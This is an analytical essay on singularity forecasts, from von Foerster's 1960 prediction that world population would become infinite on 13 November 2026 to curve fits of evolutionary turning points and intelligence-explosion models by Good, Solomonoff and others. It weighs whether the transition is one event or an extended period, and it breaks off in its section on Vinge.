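# Singularity or Long Crisis: Is the Mid-21st-Century Transition a Single Event or an Extended Period?

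## What the question means, and the forecast for 13 November 2026

Over long stretches of the past, world population and economic output have grown at an accelerating rate, and turning points in the history of life have come closer together. Many of the curves that researchers have fitted to these records reach infinity at a definite date, often in the first half or the middle of the twenty-first century. No real quantity can become infinite, so the trends must change by then. Some writers expect one abrupt event, some expect decades of overlapping crises, and others take the date as the start of a long slowdown. Sceptics think that the curve fitting itself produced the date.

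In November 1960, the journal *Science* published an early and famous forecast of this kind, a five-page article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to its subtitle, the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has now passed, so we can compare the forecast with the outcome.

### The 1960 paper

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In *Doomsday* (1960), he and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot started from the usual model of an animal population, in which growth per head falls as numbers rise because more animals compete for the same food. Such a population levels off along an S-shaped "logistic" curve. Demographers had already applied that curve to humanity,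 but world population passed each ceiling they predicted, as *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot proposed that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle because people communicate and so can form coalitions. In game theory terms, a species whose members cooperate closely enough acts as one player in a game against nature. A larger population then makes a more capable coalition, so the growth rate per person rises with population.

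To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and fitted a curve by least squares. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left before the formula becomes infinite. The fit put that moment at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gave 200,000 people a million years ago, which is at least thinkable, and a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

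The decimal 0.87 falls in the middle of November, but the error band runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, so the exact day was chosen for show. The *New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked around the centre of the band for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth. *Science* repeated this in an October 2026 news story, extracted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The date was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said in *Newsweek*'s *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The date spread more widely than the error band, and two weeks after publication a magazine ran the story under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (Science News, 1960).

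It is harder to tell what the authors thought would really happen. They teased both camps in the population debate of the day. The pessimists expected famine, and the authors replied that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." They joked that the optimists, who welcomed growth, must secretly hope that something would stop it. They proposed that a society with good communications could build its own population control, a "peoplo-stat" modelled on the thermostat, instead of waiting for nature to impose a limit. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which meant families of slightly more than two children. The authors called this extraordinarily difficult. They listed laws and heavy taxes on large families among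 the suggestions in circulation. Another was emigration into space, but they noted that the travellers could not be allowed to return.

The historian Alan MacEachern, who has gone through von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster and his co-authors at first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. MacEachern also reports that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was itself a joke. He reads the article as a cybernetic argument that a species clever enough to escape famine heads for a mathematical cliff, so it should deliberately regulate itself. He finds that the article doesn't specify whether that meant better contraception or coercion.

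### How the date passed

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, going by the figure in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula had given more than 25 billion for 2020. Even with the singularity moved to 2032, the end of the error band, and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion for November 2026.

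For about thirty years, though, the forecast did well, and better than its critics expected. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrongly predicted in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later checks in the same journal, including his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The real population began to drop behind the curve only around 1993, as MacEachern notes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). That was halfway between the forecast's publication and its doomsday date.

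The anniversary prompted a few assessments of the forecast. In *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall called its failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who had discussed the paper with von Foerster in person, objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). He grants that the prediction failed but argues that von Foerster never believed it and meant the formula as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

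The 1960 paper gives Rocha a good deal of support, since its subtitle is conditional and its last page explains how to make the condition false. But the paper claims only that humanity could take control, not that it would. Cohen's complaint in *Newsweek* that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children" is half right. The paper discussed smaller families, and even specified their size, but treated them as something a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", would have to bring about. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that births have fallen from 32 to 16 a year per thousand people, and from five children per woman to 2.2. The figure of 2.2 is almost exactly the setting the paper proposed for the peoplo-stat, although nobody built one for the planet.

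Interest in the subject has outlasted the date. The Complexity Science Hub scheduled its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna for the last two days of the countdown. The programme included the mathematics of singularities, the approaching population peak and "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

### Growth that doubles in half the time left

The reason why such a formula blows up takes only a few lines of mathematics. Exponential growth, the kind that savings at a fixed interest rate show, follows

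dN/dt = rN

Here dN/dt is the amount added per year and r is a constant rate. Every doubling takes the same time, about 46 years at 1.5 percent a year. N grows without limit, but it is finite on any given date.

In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises with the size reached. The simplest case is

dN/dt = N²/C

with C a constant. Dividing by N shows that the growth rate is N/C, so twice as many people grow at twice the rate. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow 1/N instead of N. Under this rule 1/N shrinks by the same amount, 1/C, every year, which means that it runs down a straight line and hits zero at some date t*. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Written out, the solution is

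N = C/(t* − t)

The date t* is the critical date, and the blow-up there is a finite-time singularity. Von Foerster's exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that this simpler formula gives almost the same results as his.

For N to double, the bottom of the fraction has to halve. Each doubling therefore takes half of the time that is left, and the next one takes half of what remains after that. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. (The 1960 paper prints the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left. This is a slip, because its own general equation gives 0.503. The slip lives on in Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, where the population doubles every 30 years in 1960 and every five in 2016. The correct figures are nearer 34 and five and a half.)

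If the population is 3 billion at the start of 1960, 66.9 years before 13 November 2026, the constant C is 3 billion times 66.9, or about 200 billion. The population in the formula doubles each time the remaining time halves. It reaches 6 billion in 1993, after 33.4 years, and 12 billion in 2010, after another 16.7. It then reaches 24 billion in 2018 and 48 billion in 2022.

The actual population was a little over 5.5 billion in 1993 and a little under 7 billion in 2010. Hart gives 4 billion for 1974 and 8 billion for 2022, and Dahl (2005), in *Population Equation*, gives about 6.5 billion for 2005. The table compares these figures with the hyperbola and with an exponential curve that starts from the same 3 billion and keeps growing at 1.5 percent, the hyperbola's growth rate in 1960.

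| Year | Hyperbolic formula (billions) | Exponential at 1.5% (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 1993 | 6 | 4.9 | a little over 5.5 |
| 2005 | 9.2 | 5.9 | about 6.5 |
| 2010 | 12 | 6.3 | a little under 7 |
| 2022 | 41 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 13 November 2026 | none | 8.2 | about 8.3 |

For the first fourteen years the two formulas give nearly the same figures, and the real population was higher than both. A good forecast for 1974 was therefore weak evidence that growth was still hyperbolic. By 1993 the curves had separated, and the real figure lay between them. The close match of the exponential in 2026 is partly luck, since the real growth rate rose above 1.5 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen well below that. Still, anyone in 1960 who had ignored two thousand years of acceleration and assumed a constant growth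 rate would have come within a few percent of the actual 2026 population.

### What a singularity in a formula means

The formula predicts biologically impossible growth well before 13 November 2026, and before people would be squeezed for space. Demographers pointed out at the time that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The formula requires faster doubling than that from the middle of 2025, when about a year and a half remains and the population has reached some 120 billion. Spread over the land area that the paper used, that is roughly 2,300 people per square mile, which is crowded but far from a squeeze. The population reaches one person per square metre of land only about half a day before the end, when it would have to double in a matter of hours.

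After the critical date, the simple formula gives a negative number of people, and the paper's version, with its exponent of 0.99, gives no real number.

A finite-time singularity means that the rule behind the formula, if it held in the first place, must stop holding by a certain date. It doesn't show what will replace the rule. In queueing theory, for example, the average wait at a shop with one till grows roughly as 1/(1 − load), where the load is the share of the cashier's time that customers take up. As the load approaches 1, the wait goes to infinity. In practice the wait never becomes infinite, because some customers give up, the manager opens a second till, or the shop shuts, and the equation is the same in each case. World population could likewise have levelled off, crashed or settled into steady exponential growth, and each of these futures was compatible with all of von Foerster's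 data.

The critical date is only the latest time at which the change can come. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* places the break in the growth pattern at about 1966, some sixty years before that date. This is consistent with the curve's apparent success up to 1993, because the population had risen above the curve during the 1960s and took a couple of decades of slower growth to fall below it.

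### Three senses of "single or extended"

The question of whether this century's transition is one event or a long period can mean three different things, and answering one settles little about the others.

The question can be about the shape of a curve. A quantity may follow a growth law up to a certain date and then break from it sharply, or it may depart from it gradually, as population did, so that no single year stands out. This can be measured, so in principle two people with the same data and the same test for a break should agree on the answer.

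The question can be about how long the change lasts compared with a human life. This is probably what matters most to people living through it, because most of them would face a five-year change in the jobs, homes and institutions they already have, while an eighty-year change gives a society time to raise and educate new generations under the new conditions. The end of hyperbolic population growth is slow by this standard. If growth stopped being hyperbolic in the 1960s and world population peaks towards the end of this century, as Hart reports from current estimates, nobody will have lived through the whole change as an adult.

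The question can also be about causes, that is, whether a troubled half-century results from one process or is a run of separate crises that happen to fall close together. The 1960 formula could not distinguish these even in principle, because its only variable is the number of people, and whatever pushes growth up or down has to act through that. The difference matters in practice because removing a single cause would end the trouble, while solving one of several separate crises would leave the rest in place.

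How abruptly a transition happens is a separate question from how many causes it has. The outbreak of the First World War has a date and the war lasted four years, but historians still argue over how many causes it had. The fall in birth rates has no date and has gone on for two generations, yet it may well turn out to have fewer causes than the war.

Much of the apparent disagreement over how long the transition lasts comes from the scale of the chart. A historian of life who speaks of a singular moment and a demographer who speaks of a century of adjustment may agree on every number. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* compares some 200,000 years in which people lived as hunter-gatherers, and probably never numbered more than 5 to 10 million, with the sixty years or so in which the population roughly trebled within one lifetime. It finds nothing remotely similar before. If those 200,000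 years were drawn on a sheet of paper a metre wide, a change that takes seventy years would be about a third of a millimetre across and would look like a point. On a chart of one person's life, the same seventy years would fill nearly the whole width. The lists of evolutionary turning points that later writers use go back to the origin of life, some four billion years ago, and on that scale even the whole of recorded history is too thin to see.

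## The shrinking intervals between turning points

The 1960 forecast relied on two thousand years of population estimates, but much of the later debate relies on the turning points since the origin of life. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades, and the fitted curves reach infinity close to von Foerster's date.

### How the lists came about

Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist and global historian, proposed in 1996 that life speeds up by a factor of about three from one phase to the next. He measured life as biomass and counted growth through both technology and genetic change. In his theory, the outputs of one phase become the inputs of the next. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, welcomes the theory as support for his findings but notes that the theory doesn't derive the acceleration quantitatively.

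Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, presented his own list of turning points at an astronomy seminar in Moscow in November 2003. He treats the biosphere and human civilisation as one evolving system. Each of the 19 entries, numbered from 0 to 18, is a phase transition, a point at which that system passes through a crisis into a new mode of development. Panov took the biological entries from the literature on fossils and bacteria. For human history he followed the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza, and he used criteria from the social psychologist Akop Nazaretyan to recognise a transition. He admits that there is no exact method for selecting the entries and offers the list as a hypothesis.

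Theodore Modis had published a similar list in 2002. His sources included a book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a museum timeline and a private communication from a Nobel-winning biochemist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced Modis's list in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* under the name "Canonical Milestones". He left out the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way, which leaves 27 entries.

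The table pairs some of Panov's entries with their nearest counterparts on the Modis–Kurzweil list.

| Panov's entry | Panov's date | Nearest Modis–Kurzweil entry | Modis–Kurzweil date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | Origin of life, oldest rocks | 4 billion years ago |
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | First complex cells, oxygen in the air | 2 billion years ago |
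| Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | Cambrian explosion, plants on land | 430 million years ago |
| Mammals replace dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | First primates, mass extinction | 54.6 million years ago |
| First stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago |
| Upper Palaeolithic revolution | 40,000 years ago | Rock art | 35,800 years ago |
| Neolithic revolution | 9,000–12,000 years ago | Invention of agriculture | 11,000 years ago |
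| First states and writing | 4000–3000 BC | Wheel, writing, early empires | about 2900 BC |
| Printing and manufacture | AD 1500 | Renaissance, printing press | about 1460 |
| Steam and electricity | 1830 | Industrial Revolution | 1775 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 |

### How far the lists are independent

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, credits Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil with finding the acceleration independently, from different sources and with different mathematics. Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who builds mathematical models of long-run history, corresponded with Panov and Modis about their two dated lists. He reports in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025) that neither knew of the other's work. Panov's original Russian article cites thirty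 works, nearly all in Russian or in Russian translation, and Modis used none of them.

The lists also differ more than the table shows, because it includes only entries with a near match. The origin of life is the only entry with more or less the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, but Panov has no comparable entries.

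Still, the lists are less independent than they look. Kurzweil took the "Canonical Milestones" from Modis, so they can't count as a separate finding. Panov took his entries for human history from writers who had already concluded that history was accelerating. Diakonov had suggested in 1994 that history was approaching a "singularity", and Kapitza had estimated in 1996 that each phase of human development was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov says his result confirms these earlier estimates, but part of his data came from the same two authors. Even lists drawn from entirely different books can share well-known events, because almost any general history will include farming, writing, printing and the steam engine.

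### Panov's formula

Panov describes an idealised version of his list with the formula

t(n) = t* − T/αⁿ

Here n is the number of the transition, counting from 0, t(n) is its date, and t* is the critical date. T is the length of the whole record, about 4 billion years, and α (alpha) is the factor by which the time left before t* shrinks with each transition.

The fraction T/αⁿ is the time left. At the origin of life, n is 0 and the time left is T. With each later transition, the time left shrinks by a factor of α. Panov's value for α is 2.67, so each phase uses up about 63 percent of the time left. Since every phase takes the same share of a shrinking remainder, each is shorter than the one before by a factor of 2.67. Similarly, each doubling in the population formula takes half of the time left.

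With T at exactly 4 billion years, the formula puts the next three transitions at 1.5 billion, 561 million and 210 million years before the critical date. Panov's dates are 1.5 billion, 570 million and 235 million years ago. The match is worse further down the list. For the Neolithic revolution, number 12, the formula gives about 30,000 years, roughly three times the real figure. Panov also let T vary in his fit, which spreads such errors more evenly.

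To find the best values, he took logarithms:

lg(t* − t(n)) = lg T − n lg α

On a graph of the logarithm of the time left before the critical date, t*, against the number of the transition, a perfect series would form a straight line whose slope gives α. The choice of t* affects the last few points most, and they drop below the line if t* is too early and flatten out above it if t* is too late. Panov adjusted all three quantities to fit the line as closely as possible to the points and found α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. He thought it "funny" that α is so close to the constant e (about 2.718).

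The actual intervals are less regular than the formula implies. Most of Panov's intervals are between 2 and 3.5 times as long as the next one, which fits Tsirel's finding that the ratio is nearly constant for most entries on both lists, but the extremes are about 1.1 and 7. Panov says that any date on his list can move by up to 30 percent, measured back from the present, without harming his analysis. This is reasonable for α, which depends on the whole list. Such a shift matters more for t*, because 30 percent of the time since 1950 was already about 16 years when he wrote, as much as the margin of error he gives for the critical date.

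The formula is also linked to population growth. Korotayev (2022) reports Kapitza's observation that world population grew by about the same factor between each pair of successive transitions in human history. Alexey Fomin, another writer on these series, puts that factor at about 2.8. We should expect a factor close to 2.67 if population follows a hyperbola with roughly the same critical date, because population then multiplies by 2.67 whenever the time left before that date is divided by 2.67. But Panov's entries for human history partly follow Kapitza's, so some of the agreement may come from how he built the list.

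### Korotayev's re-analysis

Korotayev fitted a curve to the frequency of the transitions. Panov had already graphed this frequency, but he fitted his curve to their dates. Korotayev's measure is the macrodevelopment rate, the number of phase transitions per year, which he estimates as one divided by the interval between one transition and the next. In the Russian version of Panov's list, for example, 41 years separate the information revolution of 1950 from a further entry for 1991, the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information. The rate for 1950 is therefore 1/41, or about 0.024 transitions a year.

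Korotayev then searched for the critical date at which a curve of the form C/(t* − t)^β came closest to these rates. C and β are constants, and when β is 1 the curve is a simple hyperbola. The best value of β was 1.003 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 1.01 for Panov's. He rounded both to 1, which gives

y = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Modis–Kurzweil list

y = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list

where y is the macrodevelopment rate in year t. The rounding raises the rate at the origin of life by about a quarter on Panov's list, which hardly shows on a graph that covers nearly eight powers of ten.

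Both formulas give roughly one transition per century when two hundred years are left, one per thousand years when two thousand are left, and one per billion years when two billion are left. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2023) states the general rule that the rate rises tenfold when the time left falls to a tenth.

The reported fit is very close. R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is 0.9989 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.9991 for Panov's. An exponential curve fits the Modis–Kurzweil list much worse, with an R² of 0.2755. Korotayev cites this as evidence against Kurzweil's description of the acceleration as exponential. The choice of curve matters here because an exponential curve has no critical date.

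An R² of 0.999 makes the fit sound more precise than it is. Korotayev fitted the logarithms of rates that range from one transition in 2.5 billion years to one in 41 years. Over so wide a range, an error that would be serious in most fields barely lowers R². With Panov's dates, the rates still typically differ from the curve by about a fifth. When Korotayev applied the same method to phases of the universe since the Big Bang, where the rate falls over time, the rates covered about sixty powers of ten and R² was 0.999996.

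Panov's formula and Korotayev's hyperbola describe the same pattern. If the time left before the critical date shrinks by a constant factor α at every step, the rate of turning points equals a constant, α/(α − 1), divided by the time left. When α is 2.67, this constant is 1.6. Korotayev's curve for Panov's list, before he rounded the exponent, corresponds to a constant of between 1.5 and 1.8 over the period it covers, so his close fit to that list is largely Panov's straight line in another form. The Modis–Kurzweil list gives a more useful comparison because it comes from a different author and contains more entries. Its intervals shrink by a factor of only about 2.1 on average, but the same type of curve fits it and the critical date is almost the same. The value of α therefore depends a good deal on how finely someone divides up the past.

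### Why the dates disagree

Korotayev's two dates are close together, but other calculations from the same material give a wider range. Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, reports that Panov's formula gives 2064 for human history alone, starting from the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals. Nazaretyan writes that the researchers reached a "unanimous" result, a singularity around the middle of the twenty-first century.

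| Source | Data | Quantity fitted | Critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panov | Panov's list, from the origin of life | Time left at each numbered entry | 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list, Russian version | Transitions per year | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis–Kurzweil list | Transitions per year | 2029 |
| Korotayev | Human history only | Time left at each numbered entry | 2064 |
| Nazaretyan | Summary of Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil | None | Mid-21st century |

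Nazaretyan's summary doesn't match the work it describes. Korotayev points out that Snooks never calculated a singularity, that Kurzweil never formally extrapolated the curve, and that Panov's answer was 2004. The dates closest to mid-century are 2064 and Kurzweil's forecast of 2045, which he did not get by fitting a curve to this list.

The main cause of the remaining spread is that only the last few entries constrain the critical date much. Moving t* from 2027 to 2127 lengthens the time left at the Upper Palaeolithic revolution by a quarter of one percent, but more than doubles the time left in 1950, from 77 years to 177. The entries from four billion years of evolution help establish that there is a pattern, but we can't use them to determine whether it ends in 2004 or in 2064.

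Much of the gap between 2004 and 2027 comes from fitting different quantities. Panov's method depends on how many transitions have already happened. The transitions since AD 500 have more time left before the singularity than their place in his numbering implies, and an earlier critical date reduces the mismatch. Korotayev's method ignores the numbering and uses the length of each interval. If α is 2.67, the time left at any transition should be 1.6 times the interval that follows it. The 41 years from 1950 to 1991 then give a singularity in about 2016, the 115 years before 1950 give 2019, and the interval from about 1500 to 1835 gives 2036. All three dates are later than 2004, so fitting the intervals produces a later date.

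The critical date comes out at 2064 because of the period chosen. Panov's intervals shrink a little more slowly over the last 125,000 years than over the whole record, and slower shrinking leaves more time after the last entry. With the critical date at 2064, the remaining time falls from about 125,000 years to 114 in eight steps, an average factor of 2.4 per step.

The choice of events also matters, above all at the end of the list. If Panov had ended his Russian list with the arrival of the smartphone in 2007 instead of the events of 1991, the last interval would be 57 years and would point to about 2041. Korotayev used Panov's Russian dates because the English version draws partly on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, and he took the midpoint where Panov gave a range. He found another of Kurzweil's charts more convincing but could not trace its data. The Russian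 researcher Sergey Grinchenko had already arrived at 1981 using a different list and method.

Neither Panov nor Korotayev treats the exact year as the main result. Malkov notes in a Russian discussion of these graphs that Panov doesn't insist on his value of t*, because the dates of the events are uncertain, and cares more about the regularity itself. Korotayev was impressed that his fit to Panov's list gave the same year as von Foerster's population curve, but he attributes the exact match largely to coincidence.

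### What the fit describes and what it leaves open

The fits show that, on two lists by different people, the intervals between major turning points shorten roughly in proportion to the time left before some date in the early or mid-21st century. Panov calls his formula a description of the facts, not a theory of evolution, and warns against using it for serious predictions about the far future or the very distant past.

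Panov hypothesizes that the pattern extends back one more step, to before life began. In that case, the chemical evolution that led to the first organisms should have taken 5 to 7 billion years, but the geological record leaves less than 0.2 billion years for it on Earth. He suggests that most of this evolution took place on older planets and that life then travelled to Earth through space. A simpler conclusion is that the pattern did not hold before the first entry on the list.

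The formula has a similar problem at its other end. With a critical date of 2004 and α at 2.67, the transitions after 1950 should have come in about 1984, 1996, 2001 and 2003, with infinitely many more before the critical date. With a critical date of 2027, they move to about 1998, 2016, 2023 and 2025. Even if someone finds a suitable event for each of these years, the intervals soon become too short to contain separate transitions, so the pattern has to break, as the population curve did.

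The formula can't show how long a transition lasts because it uses a single date for each one. Panov's Neolithic revolution lasted about three thousand years and his urban revolution about a thousand, and he acknowledges in a later chapter that the transitions often had no exact beginning or end. The formula also doesn't measure a transition's size, since the origin of life and the arrival of the steam engine each count as one. The lists are therefore compatible with a transition that takes a few years or most of a century. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* (2015), Panov interprets the singularity as a period covering roughly the first half of this century, while Korotayev interprets it as an inflection point after which evolution slows down.

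## The case for a single event

Panov and Korotayev fitted curves that cannot continue past a certain date, but the curves don't show what would stop them. Writers who expect one abrupt change usually start from a cause instead, which is that people create minds more capable than their own and those minds take over the work of creating better ones. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes this change as a discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents.

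The idea comes in at least three versions. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) cites a taxonomy by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that sorts them by their best-known advocates. The statistician I. J. Good expected a single runaway feedback process with a single cause. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected a boundary past which human forecasts fail. Ray Kurzweil expects a smooth curve of progress to cross a threshold that he chooses himself.

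### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would design them.

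This is a strong argument for a single event because it needs only one threshold, the point at which machines can improve their own design. Until then, progress depends on human designers, whose native ability hardly changes from one generation to the next. Afterwards, each improvement to the machines also makes them better designers. This changes the growth law, and a chart of earlier progress might not show the change coming.

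Good didn't say how long each machine would take to design a better successor. It could be a week or a century. Chalmers restates the argument as a series of premises and adds "soon after" to each step. He cautiously defines this as "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. He expects the later steps to be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

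Chalmers also identifies the assumption that the argument most depends on. His proportionality thesis holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The obvious objection is diminishing returns. He gives the example of a 10 percent gain that yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, these gains would compound to about 21 percent. Every machine in the chain would be better than its designer, as Good requires, but there would be no explosion.

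Chalmers replies that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system over perhaps a hundred steps, provided that those steps add up to superintelligence. It could also be about programming ability instead of intelligence as such, if better programmers can write still better programmers. This reply requires much less of the thesis, but it doesn't show that returns hold up for a hundred steps, which would have to be measured. Chalmers also allows that disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop the process at any stage.

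### Doublings of 4, 2 and 1 years

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of how machines can learn from data, estimated the timing of the feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. He reasoned that if machines came to do as much computer science as people do, the total amount of research would double, so the next doubling of computing power per dollar would take two years instead of four.

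If capability first doubles in four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on. Starting from 1, capability after t years is 8/(8 − t), which goes to infinity at eight years. This is von Foerster's hyperbola with capability in place of population. Yudkowsky published a short version of the argument in 1996, which Chalmers quotes, in which speed doubles two years after machines match humans, again after another year, then after six months, and then after three. Yudkowsky expected the singularity by 2021 but later marked the article obsolete.

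The table shows how much depends on the rule for the length of each doubling. The first doubling takes four years in every row.

| Length of each doubling | Years until 2nd doubling | 5th | 10th | 20th | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 years | 8 | 20 | 40 | 80 | none |
| 4 years divided by the number of the doubling | 6 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 14.4 | none |
| Half as long as the one before | 6 | 7.75 | 7.99 | 7.99999 | 8 years |
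| Half as long as the one before, but at least 3 months | 6 | 7.75 | 9 | 11.5 | none |

Acceleration alone is not enough to produce an endpoint. In the second row, the doublings take 4, 2, 1⅓ and 1 years and eventually become arbitrarily short, yet their sum grows without limit. The third row has an endpoint because each doubling shortens the next by the same proportion. Two doublings wouldn't be enough to tell the last three rows apart.

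In practice each doubling probably has a minimum length, because building a chip factory, running an experiment or training a model takes time. Once doublings reach that minimum, they stop getting shorter and growth becomes exponential. With a minimum of three months, capability rises 64-fold in eight years and about 16,000-fold in ten. Capability never becomes infinite, but people living through this would hardly notice the difference. With a minimum of one year, capability rises 16-fold in eight years and 64-fold in ten, which is still very fast but gives institutions some time to react. The case for an abrupt event therefore depends more on how short a doubling can be than on whether there is a true singularity.

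### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff's own model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, so in the first equation the community grows at a rate equal to spending times the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant A is 0.1733, which gives the old four-year doubling as long as c stays at 1.

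Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term is the same one that made the population formula go to infinity. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculates that c becomes infinite in 4.62 years. With R at 0.1 it takes 11.11 years, and with R at 0.01 it takes 21.51, so cutting spending a hundredfold delays this by only about 17 years. Solving the equation exactly lowers each figure by about a tenth of a year.

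He took the middle case as his example. In 1985 the hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion. Falling prices would bring that down to 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million a year would then lead to the "infinity point" in about 2036, if someone had also worked out a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take from 1 to 50 years.

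On this path, the community takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the end. So even the clearest model of a single event includes a decade of build-up, with most of the growth in the final year.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he claimed only a growth factor of at least 100. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, but for technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

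A small change to the model shows why he was right to worry. His equations assume that every doubling of computing power takes the same number of researcher-years. If each doubling instead takes twice as many as the one before, the second equation becomes dx/dt = Ac and the endpoint disappears. With R at 0.1, the community then settles into a constant doubling time of about five years. If the difficulty rises more slowly than that, the endpoint still occurs, but later.

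Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, finds the same kind of dividing line in a model without money. Machine intelligence A grows at a rate proportional to Aⁿ, so there is an endpoint if n is greater than 1 and exponential growth if n equals 1. If the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, there is also no endpoint, and growth behaves like the second row of the table. Kendiukhov separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence passes ours, from a "strong" one, in which it goes to infinity in finite time. A weak singularity can happen on any growing curve, including a straight line.

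The model also helps explain why some people find the idea of an imminent singularity persuasive. In Kendiukhov's illustration, the human brain has a hundredfold lead over machines, and machine performance doubles every 18 months. Machines catch up in ten years, and their performance becomes infinite 2.2 years later. If the true lead is ten times larger, the date moves by less than five years. But this result depends on n being greater than 1, and Kendiukhov notes that no one can estimate n from the present trend because the feedback hasn't begun yet.

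### Vinge's limit to prediction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quotes Good's argument and agrees that it captures "the essence of the runaway". He lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He says he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

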